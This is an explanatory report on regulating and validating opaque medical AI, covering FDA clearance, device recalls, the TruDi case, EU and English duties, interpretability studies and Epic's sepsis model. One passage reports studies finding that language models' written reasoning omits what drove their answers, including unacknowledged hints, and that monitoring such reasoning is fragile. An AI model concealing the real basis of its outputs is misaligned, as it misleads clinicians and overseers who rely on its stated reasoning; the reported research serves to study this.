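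The invented hospital's sorting software probably is too, because it is meant to find patients who need care today. But FDA gives no example of software that sorts an inbox, and a supplier could call the product "inbox management" and claim the administrative exclusion. The hospital should ask the supplier to state in writing which exclusion it relies on, and why.

### Bed allocation, referral sorting and other tools that escape review

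Makers of bed-allocation software can also try to claim the administrative exclusion. The law lists admissions, though not bed allocation, and finding an empty bed looks like office work. The argument is reasonable for a program that tracks which rooms are clean, but much weaker for one that decides which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed.

A maker of referral-sorting software can avoid FDA review before sale in two ways. It can present the software as appointment scheduling, or it can cite FDA's example of back-pain software that recommends either a surgeon or conservative care and needs no such review. In that example, FDA assumes that a professional reviews the recommendation and that the condition is not an emergency. But a few patients with apparently chronic back pain have a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, and putting them on a slow pathway could leave them paralysed.

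Some products combine device and non-device functions. Scale AI's referral agent, for example, ranks referrals by urgency and also moves appointments. FDA concentrates on the device functions of such products, so a clearance for a sepsis alarm is not evidence about the scheduling agent in the same package.

Some opaque systems fail FDA's condition about reviewing the basis of a recommendation, but others may meet it. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the doctor can't see which items from the record it uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables mattered most. FDA treats it as a device. However, much of what FDA asks makers to disclose concerns the general method, the data and the test results. A maker can supply all of these without being able to explain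 any individual label, so a nurse may have good information about the software in general but none about the decision in front of her.

### What clearance by similarity requires

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent". Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

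Clearance does not require a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the time they start using the device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that many AI devices therefore enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation, said in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that makers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI. Riskier devices go through premarket approval, which demands more evidence, so hospitals should not let a salesperson use "cleared" and "approved" interchangeably.

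FDA also has fewer people to examine these products. Current and former employees told Reuters that one unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists after cuts in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. The health department replied that FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any product.

The hypothetical hospital should compare the intended use in the clearance with its own task description, line by line. If the FDA cleared the software to advise nurses who read every message the same day, the clearance does little to support its use in a hospital that lets routine messages wait two days.

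A maker normally needs a new clearance for any change to a device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but since 2022 the law has let FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes each intended change, how it will test the result, and what risks the change might bring. For example, the supplier of the invented system might plan to retrain it every six months and release the new version only if it still catches at least 95% of urgent messages in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the others. A version that passed could go to hospitals without another FDA review, while an extension to messages about children would need one. The plan stops some bad updates, but a new version could pass the test overall and still do worse for one group of patients.

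FDA is still working out how to review generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach that would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Makers might have to test the software's competence somewhat as examiners test doctors, first on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use. FDA also recognises that software that decides when to escalate care can do harm by escalating too often, as with the invented hospital's swamped queue, as well as too rarely.

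FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients might get useful tools sooner, but hospitals would have more to do, including discovering some of the faults that a trial could have found.

The paper creates no new requirements. FDA has given "breakthrough" status to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This status helps a maker through development and review, and a supplier may well advertise it, but it does not mean FDA has cleared the product.

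### How often makers recall AI devices

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, and delay or loss of function caused another 44. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research reported for 510(k) devices in general.

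The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number, so a single device could count several times, and the recalled devices averaged three recalls each. About 97% of all the devices had no recall in their first year, and about 92% had none in their first five. The absence of a recall is only weak reassurance, because a recall happens after somebody notices a fault, and the count leaves out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

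Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar association among 903 devices, though the two studies probably share many of the same devices. Neither result proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues relied on FDA's public summaries, so some devices counted as unvalidated may have had studies that the summaries left out. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm their numbers.

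Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units and be better at finding faults, in which case some of the extra recalls would reflect diligence.

A hospital can act on these results without knowing the cause. It can do more of its own testing when a product lacks a clinical study, and check products most strictly in their first year on the market.

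### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the product, which had been on sale for about three years. Reuters found that FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the announcement, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

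Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims. Acclarent denies them, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links the product or its AI to any injury.

Nobody has shown that the AI caused these injuries. Reports to the FDA are often incomplete, several may describe the same incident, and they are not meant to establish causes. The before-and-after comparison doesn't account for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi twelve times as often after the change, the reports could have risen twelvefold without operations becoming more dangerous. Publicity about AI may also have led people to report problems they would once have ignored.

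A hospital that used TruDi could have learned more from its own records. When a supplier adds AI to familiar equipment, staff can count the operations and the errors in instrument position with the old version and with the new one. These counts would give an error rate for each version, though one hospital's numbers may be too small to establish whether the rate changed.

### Separate duties for makers and hospitals in Europe and England

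For "high-risk" systems, the European Union's AI Act adds duties to those in existing device law. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and those in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Makers must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and report serious incidents. Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, give oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the maker and stop using it.

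The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will apply for much of a five-year contract signed in late 2026, so a hospital signing one should settle now how the supplier will comply. It may also need advice on which duties apply, since sorting an ordinary inbox may not count as emergency triage and a bed-allocation tool might fall outside the high-risk class.

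England has two clinical safety standards for health software, and they apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 binds the maker and DCB0160 binds the hospital. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, and produce its own hazard log and safety case. The hospital can draw on the maker's documents but can't simply adopt them. The maker can foresee that its server might stop, but it can't know that this hospital's night team answers only telephone calls.

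American hospitals have voluntary guidance that covers some of the same topics. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published it in September 2025. They advise hospitals to make named people responsible for AI, check tools for risk and bias before use, monitor them afterwards, train staff, tell patients where appropriate, and report safety problems confidentially. Because the guidance is voluntary, accreditation does not prove that a hospital follows it.

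### What to demand from a supplier

FDA's decision-support guidance is a useful basis for a disclosure request even when the product is not a device, because it asks for the kinds of facts that a clinician needs. The invented hospital should ask for these in writing before it signs:

- **Test populations.** How many patients and messages did the supplier test, from which hospitals and in what years? How many messages were urgent, and what were the results by age, sex, language and type of illness?
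- **Exclusions.** Which cases did the supplier leave out of the test, and which patients does it say the software is unsuitable for?
- **Inputs.** Which parts of the record does the software use, and what does it do when one is missing or wrong?
- **Known failures.** What complaints, incidents and recalls has the supplier had, and what did it find when it investigated them?
- **Updates.** How much notice will the hospital get, what will have changed, and can it stay on the old version while it tests the new one? If FDA has approved a change plan, the hospital should ask for a copy.

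Excluding cases from a test can improve the result without anyone lying. Suppose the invented system's supplier collected 220 urgent messages and dropped 20 because its reviewers disagreed about them. The software caught 190 of the remaining 200, the advertised 95%. If it would have caught only half of the 20 dropped messages, its sensitivity across all 220 would be about 91%. At the invented hospital, that would mean about 265 missed patients a year instead of 146.

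Suppliers may be less willing to discuss failures. The FDA received at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all the reports, that its device had missed only one event and that no patient had been harmed, but it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. Medtronic may be right, but a hospital can't check its conclusion without those details. The contract should therefore entitle the hospital to a full account of any incident involving its own patients.

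The hospital should also ask its own staff about payments from the supplier. Federal payment records show that the surgeon in both TruDi lawsuits received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024. Such fees are legal and common and do not show that a product is bad, but the people choosing it should know about them.

### Who is liable when an opaque system errs

In American and English law, a patient who sues a nurse or a hospital for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. A nurse who read a message about crushing chest pain and left it because the software had marked it "routine" would struggle to blame the software. If nobody read the message because managers had moved the nurses to other work, the patient would have a stronger case against the hospital.

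The patient may also sue the maker over a defective product. Clearance is not necessarily a defence, and it can protect the maker less than premarket approval, which is a stricter review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the United States Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance, partly because that process was concerned with equivalence rather than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims over a device with premarket approval.

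Any of these claims is harder to prove when the system is opaque, because the patient may have to show what went wrong inside it. The TruDi suits were still in progress when Reuters reported on them in February 2026, so it was not yet settled who would pay. Acclarent argues that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. A court order keeps some of the evidence from the public.

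The EU is making such claims easier. Its new product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order a maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the patient shows that this is likely. These rules do not apply in England.

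The contract largely determines how responsibility is divided between the hospital and the supplier. The supplier may require a nurse to review every output, or limit its liability to a year's fees, which would cover little of the cost of a serious brain injury. The hospital should negotiate these terms before it signs, then make sure its staff can do the reviewing it has promised. It should also record each message, its label, the software version and when a nurse opened the message. Without those records, it may be impossible to establish whether a patient waited because of the software, the staffing or the nurse.

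## What can be learned by looking inside the model

A hospital's records can show that the software marked a message "routine", but not why. To find out why, somebody has to examine how the model turns its input into an output. Researchers have found dangerous faults this way, including one that an ordinary accuracy test would have counted as a success. It is much less certain that the same methods can prove a model free of such faults, or repair one that has them.

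### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum formula behind simple risk scores. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients.

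The warning came from a less accurate model whose rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that was keeping them alive.

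The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, since the networks had been trained on the same data, but nobody found the rule inside them. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed removing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case the networks would have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but there the researchers could simply change the weight on asthma from negative to positive.

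An accuracy test on past patients would not have exposed the fault. Asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care and survived, so the test would have counted a low predicted risk for them as correct. Caruana (2022) points out in his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model would work well for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment.

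The same problem could arise at the invented hospital. Suppose a specialist nurse phones every heart-failure patient each morning, so few of their messages need same-day care. Software trained on those messages could learn to treat any message containing the words "heart failure" as less urgent. It would do well in tests but become dangerous the week the hospital stopped the calls.

### The X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

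In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

Radiology reports suggested pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network that could tell where an image came from already had a good clue to the answer. Zech and colleagues checked how good by ranking the images by hospital alone, ignoring what they showed. That gave 0.861. When they scored the network within each hospital, where the clue is useless, it managed 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as it had at home. The 0.931 was high mainly because the test rewarded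 it for telling two hospitals apart. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true figure there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

They then tested the explanation by varying each hospital's pneumonia rate in the training images, and found that the network relied more on which hospital an image came from when the rates differed more. With a rate of 5% for both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

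To find out how a network could tell which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify each image's source. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

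Other researchers have found the same problem in models that detect COVID-19 on X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, the researchers cropped the images to the lungs, but the networks still learned to use differences between image sources.

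A model that a hospital builds only for itself can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments had scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they looked at the images themselves.

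### Models that people can read

The asthma rule was easy to find because someone could read the model. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 items of information about each, and fitted a generalised additive model. It resembles an ordinary risk score, but with a curve for each item instead of a fixed weight:

s = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms that combine two items, such as age and cancer

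The sum s becomes a probability in the same way as before. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at, with the patient's value along the bottom and the points it adds to the risk up the side. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and each point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. One point would raise a patient's risk from 11%, the average in this dataset, to about 25%.

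The asthma graph again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had not recognised this. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero for any rate they considered normal.

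Using a model that people can read did not reduce accuracy here. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and was close to the neural networks' earlier results on these patients.

A readable model shows its calculation, but someone still has to spot what is wrong with it. Most doctors would question a graph that shows asthma as protective, though they might not question a small jump in risk at age 67. Caruana and colleagues noticed that jump and could only guess at its cause. Size is also a problem, because nobody is going to check thousands of graphs carefully. The researchers' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with the six largest terms for each of three patients.

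### Explanations added afterwards

When a model is too complicated to read, suppliers often add an explanation to each output, which for images is usually a heat map. One common kind uses the last stage of the network, where the image has become a coarse grid, and calculates how much each square adds to the score. The map shows which areas affected the score, but not what the network detected there. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to pneumonia or to the grain of a particular scanner. So many squares revealed which hospital an image came from that a map centred on the lungs would have been no reassurance about the pneumonia network.

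Another kind of explanation comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues' criticism that the opaque model still makes the decisions. The simple model can also match the opaque one closely overall and still differ from it on the most important cases. At the invented hospital, a simple model that agreed with the software on 98% of messages would disagree on 8 of the 400 each day, and those could be the 8 urgent ones.

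*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that explainability methods can be unstable and often lack clinical validation. Explanations can also affect how readily staff notice a wrong output.

Many language models now write pages of reasoning before they answer. A nurse can read this reasoning, but it can leave out factors that drove the answer. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, cite experiments in which such omissions were systematic. In one well-known design, researchers arrange the example questions so that the correct choice is always "A". Models then choose "A" more often and justify it with arguments that don't mention the pattern.

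Developers have acknowledged that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint that researchers had slipped into a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The same year, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere described monitoring this reasoning as useful but fragile, since changes in training could make it less informative. Newer models may be better or worse, so a hospital should ask for measurements on the version it would use.

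The software's stated reasoning is still worth keeping. If the software writes that a patient's chest pain is probably nothing because she is 34, the hospital has found a fault that it can investigate. Sensible reasoning beside a "routine" label is much weaker evidence that the software judged the case well, because something else may have produced the label.

### Probes, and a model that held more than it used

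Researchers can also read the model's internal state directly instead of its text, usually with a probe, a small formula fitted to the model's internal numbers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model that anyone can download. The model has 28 layers, or stages of computation, and at each layer it holds 3,584 numbers for every piece of the text. The researchers averaged these numbers over the message and fitted the same formula as in a simple risk score, but with weights for the 3,584 averages instead of for pulse and age. They fitted the probe to four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, so that it was never tested on cases used to fit it. They repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every case had been used for testing.

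A successful probe proves that the model's internal state contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably recover the length of a message even if length has no effect on the label.

Basu and colleagues used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of those contained a hazard. Three physicians decided which cases were hazardous. The hazards ranged from severe allergic reactions to privacy problems and patients not taking their prescriptions, so a case could count as hazardous even if the patient didn't need care that day.

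When asked to assess the cases in its own words, Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and did not flag 84% of the harmless cases. The best probe, which read layer 23 of the same model, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

That subtraction is not quite valid, because one number is an AUROC and the other is a sensitivity. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of all cases correctly, making 15 errors in 400. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe would still have found 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%. So the gap is real, though its size depends on two weaknesses in the study.

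Qwen's measured sensitivity depended partly on how its answers were scored. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted it as a miss if it contained none of them. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead, which means much the same. With a better list of phrases, its measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%.

The other weakness is the mixture of cases, and the X-ray study is a useful warning here. Most of the hazards were written by a physician, while most of the harmless cases were real messages. A formula that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better, but it may have relied partly on style. It already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, which suggests that much of the signal lies in the choice of words. The probe's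 results on the real messages alone would help settle this, but with only 12 hazards they would be imprecise.

### Four attempts to correct the misses

If the information is inside the model, perhaps one can make the model act on it. Basu and colleagues tried four methods, all of which change the model's internal numbers while it runs.

The first method used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose makers built it to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. The researchers overrode the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. For the second method, they trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites Qwen's internal state as a longer list of features, hoping each would represent something recognisable. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and amplified the top 20.

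The other two methods change Qwen's internal state as it writes its answer. The researchers averaged the internal state over the hazards Qwen had flagged and subtracted the average over the hazards it had missed. This gave them a direction from "missed" towards "flagged", and they added a multiple of it to the internal state. One method did this at layer 22, which they chose by tracking how highly the model ranked words such as "911" and "ambulance" at each layer. The other did it at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

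These are the best results for each:

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding labelled concepts (Steerling-8B) | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Turning up hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Pushing at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Overriding labelled concepts worked no better than overriding random ones, which corrected 26 misses but turned 29 correct detections into misses. Changing the autoencoder's features had no effect. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. Their autoencoder was also trained on only 400 cases, so changing the features of a better one might have an effect.

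Pushing at layer 23 worked only at high strength. At low strength it fixed five cases and broke five, about the same as a push in a random direction. At medium strength it clearly beat a random push, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could repeat the comparison at the strength that gave 24%.

Even the 24% may be too high, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards on which they tested it. Also, by the better phrase list, at least 40 of Qwen's 79 misses were not misses, so some of the "fixes" may have changed only the wording. The table also leaves out the harmless cases. A push that made the model recommend urgent care for everybody would fix every miss, so a hospital would need to know how many new false alarms the push caused.

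A change that fixes 24% of misses and breaks 6% of correct detections helps a model that misses half the hazards, but it would do far more harm than good at the invented hospital. The software there misses 146 urgent messages a year and catches 2,774. The change would catch 35 of the missed messages but miss about 170 that the software now catches, so the yearly misses would nearly double, to about 280. The percentages would surely differ for another model, but a small rate of breakage does more harm in a better system because there are more correct detections to break.

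Basu and colleagues suggest a more promising use for the probe, as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. The alarm doesn't change the main model, so it can add work but can't undo a correct detection. The invented hospital could not attach one to a rented model, because suppliers rarely give customers access to a model's internal state. It could instead run a small open model beside the rented one and probe that. The hospital would then have to test the probe like any other classifier.

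### Clinical concepts inside eleven open models

The October 2026 study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues is more optimistic and in some ways more careful. They took 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a billing code for the main diagnosis, and grouped the codes into 17 broad categories such as circulatory and respiratory disease. In all eleven Qwen and Gemma models they examined, they found internal features that responded to particular categories. The best single features had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.92. These features responded much less to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" than to a full clinical note, so they were not just detecting disease names.

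Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They asked each model to choose the right category, pushed its internal state towards that category, and measured how the probability of the right answer changed on summaries they had set aside. In the Qwen models, it rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. A random push of the same size had a smaller effect, and pushes in the opposite direction lowered the probability. In the Gemma models, the gains were between 0.1 and 2 points, and for two of the six the confidence interval included zero. The researchers conclude that all eleven models use these concepts, but the evidence is weak for some of the Gemma models.

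When three of the models wrote a diagnosis freely, pushing produced one or two more correct categories per hundred cases. The effect is real, and it fits Basu and colleagues' results better than the two papers' titles suggest. Both teams could easily read medical information from the internal state but could change the output only a little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that a layer where a concept is easy to read may be a poor place to intervene. In one Qwen model, pushing had more than ten times as much effect at some layers as at others where the concept was equally readable.

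Neither study can show whether the invented hospital's own software will miss a heart attack. The category "circulatory disease" is too broad for that, since it covers both heart attacks and varicose veins. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps the layers of larger models that handle symptoms, diseases and drugs. In some layers, descriptions of late-stage Parkinson's disease lay closer to descriptions of a healthy person than descriptions of earlier stages did. This odd finding is a good reason to test the models on Parkinson's patients, but it doesn't prove that they give those patients wrong answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of this research, lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

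### Must a hospital understand a system before it uses one?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start, rather than opaque models with explanations added. The pneumonia case strongly supports her, because experts could see the fault in the readable model and repair it, and the model was as accurate as the alternatives on that dataset. If a hospital wants a risk score based on a few dozen items in the record, it should ask why a readable model wouldn't be enough.

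Rudin's advice is harder to follow for X-rays and free text, which don't come as a short list of named items. Someone could write a readable program that sorts messages by keyword, but it would miss metaphors, as the phrase list does. Steerling-8B was an attempt to handle free text while staying readable, but it flagged only 35% of the hazards. Overriding its hazard concepts had no more effect than overriding random ones, so its labels were not a reliable guide to how it reached an answer. Rudin could fairly reply that a model with 33,732 concepts was never readable in her sense.

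Critics call the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models let more patients die. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable models against this charge. The charge has force when a readable model is less accurate. If a readable system at the invented hospital caught 90% of urgent messages instead of 95%, it would miss another 146 patients a year. But somebody has to measure any loss of accuracy, and there was none in the pneumonia data.

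Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued more narrowly in 2021 that current explanations offer false hope because, in Basu and colleagues' summary, they don't reliably indicate when a model is wrong. The X-ray case supports this for individual patients, since a heat map could highlight the lungs whether the model was right or wrong. But the case also suggests a limit to the claim, because heat maps helped the researchers work out how a network recognised the hospital once an outside test had made them suspicious. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help people understand an opaque system and make clinicians who work with one more accurate. A hospital might therefore give heat maps to the team that investigates errors but hesitate to show them to the doctor at the bedside.

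Others think that a hospital can do without explanations if it has proof that the system is reliable. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares AI to drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose paper Ganapini (2021) summarises in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if the process that produces it has proved reliable, for example through validation and a record of successful use. They add that this does not by itself settle what the doctor ought to do.

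Most hospitals will rely on this position because they can't inspect the inner workings of the systems on sale. The X-ray case is consistent with it. The network was less reliable than its makers' own test suggested, and a test at another hospital revealed this without anyone looking inside.

The asthma case is a harder test. The neural networks' predictions about past patients were accurate, and they would probably have been accurate at other hospitals where doctors sent asthmatics to intensive care. But there was no evidence like that for aspirin, which comes from trials that gave the drug to some patients and not to others and compared the outcomes. The equivalent here would be a trial in which the model's predictions decided who went home, and the researchers thought that too dangerous to run without first reading the model. Evidence of reliability can replace an explanation only if it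 comes from the hospital's intended use, and sometimes a hospital needs an explanation before it can safely collect that evidence.

How much the system does alone also matters. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The invented hospital can borrow a method from the 1990s project without opening the supplier's software. Its archive grows by 146,000 messages a year. A statistician could fit one readable model to past messages, to see which words and diagnoses went with same-day care, and another to the labels that the new software gives the same messages. Nurses and doctors would then check both models for anything that appears to make a patient safer when it shouldn't. If they found "heart failure", someone would recognise the effect of the morning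 telephone calls. That finding alone would be reason enough to hold the software back until the hospital had tested it on heart-failure patients who don't get the calls. The readable models are only imitations and will miss some faults, so finding nothing should count for little in the safety case.

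## Testing a risk score on the hospital's own patients: the case of sepsis alerts

A hospital that can't inspect how a risk score works can still measure how often the score is right about its own patients. Statisticians call this external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Sepsis alerts are a good case because hundreds of American hospitals use the same one and several have published their results. The results range from excellent to no better than guessing, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted.

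### How one alarm reached hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) puts adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year, and cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality. Staff can start antibiotics and fluids quickly once they suspect sepsis, but it is hard to recognise. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the symptoms are vague, and that doctors struggle to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

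Epic Systems sells medical record software that, by its chief executive's count, serves 54% of American patients. It built the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model from 405,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) and released it in 2018. The model uses a weighted sum, as simple risk scores do, to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hospitals that already used Epic's records could switch it on without buying anything from another company, which probably helped it spread. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

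### What Michigan found in 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documents had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

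At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the septic patients and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. The positive predictive value was 12%. Staff had given prompt antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843, so the model flagged about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

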